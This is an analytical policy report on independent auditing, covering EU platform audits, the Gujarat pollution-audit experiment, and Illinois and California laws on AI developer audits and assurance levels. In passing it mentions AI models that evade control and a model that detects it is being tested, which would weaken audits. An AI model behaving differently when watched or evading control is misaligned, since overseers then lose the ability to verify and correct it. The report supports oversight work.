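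The EU's audits probably had some effect on procedures. Some auditors recorded faults that the platform corrected during the audit period, and KPMG reports that platforms' methods for assessing risk became more mature in the second year. The share of negative audit opinions on the duties to explain recommendations and to offer a version without profiling fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. The audits are a plausible cause, but the Commission was also putting pressure on the platforms, and there is no comparison group.

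The most important enforcement began independently of the audits. The Commission opened an investigation into X in 2023, before the first audits came out, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for breaching its transparency duties. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

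The Commission also preliminarily found in late 2026 that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed draws users into streams of harmful videos. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok rejects the finding. Because of the Commission's investigation, KPMG had given no opinion on TikTok's main risk duties in the first round of audits, so its audit could not have warned of the problem.

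### Weak design, weak enforcement and the limits of auditing

These failures have different causes and need different remedies. Some would remain even if the regulator enforced the current law perfectly, and a few would remain even under a better law.

| Cause | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the law | Employers decide whether they are covered; no minimum ratio; no public register | Platforms choose the auditor; key terms have no agreed meaning |
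| Enforcement | Misdirected complaints; superficial reviews | Commission has not stopped auditors from skipping duties under investigation |
| Auditing itself | Applicants whose race or sex is unknown; very small groups | Algorithms that change during the year; effects that are hard to measure |

New York's main problem is the design of its law. A more active department could find more defective audits, but it would still have trouble identifying employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. The city could require all employers that use hiring software to register it, even those that think the law doesn't apply to them. It could also base the legal definition of these tools on what they do, such as ranking applicants, instead of on how much weight a manager gives the ranking.

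The EU has avoided this problem because the Commission publishes a list of the platforms that need an audit, so KPMG could identify Temu and XNXX as having published none by December 2025. The EU's law has a different gap, because each platform decides what to include in the risk assessment that the auditor examines. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three yearly risk assessments had considered Grok as a risk.

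The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. An auditor can estimate the race of applicants who did not state it, but the estimates will contain errors. If only six applicants belong to a group, one decision can move the group's impact ratio from well above 0.8 to well below it. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless figures but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no figures. A recommendation system that retrains on new data may no longer behave as it did when the auditor tested it.

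### The case for imperfect early audits

Supporters of these laws can argue that somebody has to do the first audits before anyone can learn to do them well. The audits have also produced useful data. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the problem of missing applicants because the law forced employers to publish figures. They have released their dataset and code, so the next researchers don't have to spend hundreds of hours collecting the same reports.

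The EU's reports also showed how companies had interpreted vague duties. Holznagel learned from EY's audit that Facebook treats 72 hours as a "timely" period for handling a complaint. It first suspends users for "frequently" breaking the rules after seven violations in a year, and that suspension lasts only 24 hours. Holznagel considers the threshold for suspension surprisingly lenient. A regulator can dispute specific numbers like these much more easily than a promise to act promptly.

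There is less evidence that the methods are improving. By 2025 most EU auditors included a table of their opinions on every obligation, which makes the reports easier to use. But KPMG found that auditors still described their tests inconsistently. Comparison became harder in 2026 because several companies changed how they score risks and Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram reports.

The defence therefore depends on keeping old audits and making new ones comparable. In New York, some employers overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format and a duty to preserve earlier audits. These changes would cost little and require no advance in auditing. But they would not settle which employers the law covers, so the register could still contain mainly audits that employers were happy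 to publish.

On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a public consultation for an evaluation of the DSA that it aims to finish by November 2027. The evaluation gives the EU a chance to correct its regime. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* include complaint handling and codes of conduct, but not the yearly audits.

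## Who audits AI companies, and who checks the auditors?

X could replace the auditor that had criticised it because EU law lets each platform choose and pay its own auditor. Companies in many other fields do the same, and a new Illinois law extends the practice to AI developers.

### Why the client's money matters

Suppose an audit firm charges an AI company $500,000 a year and expects to keep the client for another eight years. If the firm loses the client over a critical report, it gives up $4 million in revenue. A rule against paying more for a good result does not remove this pressure, because the client can still hire another firm next year.

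Credit ratings offer some evidence that such pressure has an effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. But two agencies can differ in many ways besides who pays them, so an experiment that changes the payment arrangement is much better evidence.

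### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a certified firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

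The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
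4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
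| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: backcheck readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which suggests that they invented numbers that would not attract attention.

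The evidence that the reform made auditors more truthful is very strong. The researchers chose the plants at random, and audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. But the second row of the table shows that some false reporting continued.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

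The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants improved. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold were warned of closure or had their utilities cut off over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants that exceeded it by under 50%. Only the worst polluters were therefore likely to face serious penalties if an audit reported their pollution accurately.

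The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the backchecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay a fee to the state, which would pay the auditors. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI law, and it could collect audit fees in much the same way.

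Random assignment would be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few may be qualified to audit an advanced AI developer. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign auditors for longer than a year where this initial learning takes a lot of effort. The company still couldn't dismiss an auditor after an unwelcome report.

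Backchecks work if a second person can repeat the measurement. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar results, unless the plant's emissions have changed. For the retailer's refund agent, a second inspector could reread a random 600 of the 3,000 decisions the first judged, which would take about 50 hours. A judgement such as "the company manages its risks adequately" is much harder to backcheck, because two honest auditors may disagree.

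The study also suggests that better audits will change little unless somebody acts on their findings. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but an AI company that faces only a small fine may prefer to accept a bad report and carry on.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first of the three to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators in the other two states dropped audit requirements that supporters had sought, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

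The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

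From the same date, each of these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

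The auditor checks whether the company complies with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached the conclusions. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its plan before it released a model. The same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor would also have reason to check whether the published results were true.

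The audit does not check each answer a company's service gives. The refund agent could run on an audited company's model and wrongly refuse hundreds of customers a day without affecting the audit. The retailer would not need an audit, because it does not train such models.

The Act leaves the company to write its own plan, within a list of topics, and makes it liable if it doesn't follow the plan. This gives the company a reason to promise little. A commitment to "run these four tests on every model and delay release if it fails one" is easier to audit, but also easier to breach, than a commitment to "conduct appropriate testing".

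### How independent the Illinois auditors will be

The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the report.

But the Illinois General Assembly let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Act does not require developers to change auditors after some years, and it creates no system for repeating a sample of the auditors' work. It also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws might apply.

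A company has a reason to want a lenient auditor, because a report that it broke its own plan could help the state's attorney general take it to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may well matter more than the fine.

A federal audit could also replace the Illinois one. If Illinois recognises a federal law with substantially equivalent requirements, including third-party audits, a developer may choose to comply with that law instead.

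### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 1, 2028, how it will recognise "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports.

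SB 813 states that it does not require any company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system as a "voluntary flexible framework".

Earlier drafts of the law, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered companies a stronger reason to take part. At first, certification of a model would have given its developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case. This change seems sensible, because a lenient auditor could otherwise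 have sold protection from lawsuits.

The other law, AB 1405, covers auditors who assess whether a company's AI controls meet state law. From January 1, 2029, they must register before selling or conducting such an audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

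The rule on moving in the other direction, from auditor to client, is weaker. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply the day after they finish.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to tell the client what they could not examine and where the evidence had material gaps. This could reduce a problem in the first EU platform audits, where TikTok got worse results partly because its auditor was frank about such gaps. But the law doesn't require the client to publish the audit report.

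Auditors register by submitting a description of their services and methods. Registration does not prove their quality, and the state must declare that it does not endorse them. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

| | Gujarat's reformed system | Illinois | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No |
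| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | Usually the company |
| Does anyone repeat a random sample of the work? | Yes, 20% of readings | No | No |
| What happens to an inaccurate auditor? | Lower pay in the second year, possible loss of certification | The Act sets no penalty | Possible removal from the register |

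Illinois and California have adopted rules about conflicts of interest, but neither has adopted the main changes tested in Gujarat. The ordinary Gujarat system also had rules on paper, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. This is a good reason to doubt that such rules are enough, although the figure doesn't predict how often AI auditors will misreport, because the work and the firms are very different.

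### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both end in "no material problems found" even though one auditor saw far more than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The levels are meant for companies with "frontier" AI, meaning AI that performs no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the conclusion can cover | Status |
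|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
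| 4 | Has enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | The same range, with the greatest confidence | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its newest model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A level 1 auditor might read the company's test results and run her own tests. She could discover that the company's tests were too easy, but she might not notice if the company had given her a safer version of the model than the one it planned to release.

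At level 2, she could also read internal records and interview staff, and might find that the company had left a worse result out of its report. A company that falsified its records and told staff what to say could still mislead her.

A level 4 auditor would have to rule out that possibility. She would need to know that the records were complete, that the model she tested was the one in use, and that the company had no undisclosed models. Current tools can't establish all three. Attestation does not yet cover every part of a large system, cryptographic proofs don't fit the way companies normally run their models, and a model may detect that it is being tested. The company would also have to give outsiders access to some of its most closely guarded systems. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the top two levels practical.

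The proposal is useful because it requires auditors to state how much they relied on what the company told them. However, there is no evidence yet that companies audited at level 2 have fewer accidents than those audited at level 1. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits.

The Illinois Act doesn't require a particular level. Its auditors must assess the company's internal controls, which is closer to level 2 than testing a single model would be. But they assess those controls against the Act's requirements, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover more kinds of harm, including ordinary errors, theft of user data and addiction to AI.

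### Access without leaking secrets

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit what an auditor can take away. A competitor could use details of how a company trained its model, and a criminal could use a list of its unfixed weaknesses. If an auditor held a copy of the model's weights, thieves could steal them from the auditor as well as from the company.

Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team or having an AI system summarise it.

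These restrictions make an auditor's work harder to check. If she is not allowed to keep copies of the documents, a second auditor cannot easily tell whether the evidence supported her conclusion, and the company might have changed the documents in the meantime. She could partly solve this problem by keeping a hash of each document, which would let a later reviewer confirm that the company had produced the same file. This would work only if the company kept the documents and its security rules allowed her to record the hashes.

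Secrecy also limits what the public learns. An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them where possible, and even the state is entitled only to a redacted copy. A dishonest company could therefore hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a security matter. To reduce this risk, the auditor could state publicly whether the redactions change the overall impression the report gives.

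### Private firms, government or resident inspectors

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They argue that governments should not have to supply all the technical expertise, and that private organisations can adapt faster. This argument is plausible for AI, where methods can become outdated within months. But someone has to pay private auditors, and the Gujarat experiment shows the risk of having the audited company do it.

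Government inspectors don't depend on a company for their next contract, and they can have legal powers to demand documents or stop a service. But they can still be ineffective. Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought state inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. A government may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and may be reluctant to criticise a company whose models it uses.

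Another option is to station inspectors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at nuclear power plants, where its resident inspectors observe daily work. An inspector at an AI company could attend the meetings where the company decides whether to release a model, and would learn of many changes that a yearly visitor would miss. She would also be harder to mislead, because the company would have to keep up the deception every day.

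Resident inspectors may grow too close to the people they watch. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argued that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. That seems too pessimistic, since the same audit firms in Gujarat reported much more truthfully under different incentives. But those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, so their behavior is weak evidence about inspectors who work on site full time. Rotating inspectors regularly would reduce the risk, though each new inspector would have to learn the company's systems.

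These options can be combined, and how auditors are chosen and paid probably matters more than whether they are private or public. A state could keep a list of approved private firms, assign them to companies, pay them from a common fund and have its own staff repeat some of the work. This would use private expertise without letting companies choose their own auditors.

### Where the auditors would come from

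Illinois passed its law about a year and a half before the audit requirement begins, which gives the field some time to train auditors. These audits may require only a small number of people. If ten companies each needed a team of eight for three months, 20 people working full-time could do all the audits over a year.

But those people would need a rare combination of skills: understanding how companies train and test advanced models, how someone might steal or misuse them, and how to conduct an audit. AI companies want to hire many of the same people, and conflict-of-interest rules exclude some who have the most relevant experience. California's 12-month rule is a modest restriction. A longer one would protect independence better but make the shortage worse.

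A shortage of auditors also weakens their independence. Suppose only three firms can audit a developer, and two of them already advise it on safety. That leaves one possible auditor, so a regulator gains nothing by assigning auditors at random. Some economists expect firms to be more careful when there are few of them, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but note that US experience suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

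Auditing ordinary AI services requires different skills from auditing frontier models. If 1,000 retailers each wanted 3,000 refund decisions checked, at five minutes each, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 full-time employees for a year. Most of them would need to understand refund policies but not how to train a model. The shortage of frontier experts is therefore no reason to delay these simpler inspections.

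### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Congress created that body in 2002, and it decides who may audit those companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. A similar body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

California's system will depend largely on complaints. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state may investigate. Employees of an audit firm are well placed to notice misconduct, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation. Outsiders will rarely know enough to complain, since they may never see the audit report. New York City's experience with hiring audits shows that an agency can receive few complaints even when many audits have problems.

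Illinois has two other sources of evidence that could expose a poor audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and employees who manage such risks may report serious dangers or violations without retaliation. If an employee revealed a failed test that the audit had missed, the state could ask the auditor why. But an incident may reveal an auditor's mistake too late, and employees may not come forward.

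Random rechecks don't depend on anyone coming forward, but they deter an auditor less if she has few clients. Suppose an auditor files 15 false reports and an independent team has a 20% chance of rechecking each one. The chance that it rechecks at least one is about 96%. If she has only two clients and files two false reports, the chance falls to 36%. Because there are so few large AI developers, a regulator could instead have a second team repeat part of every audit, choosing which part only after the first auditor has signed her report.
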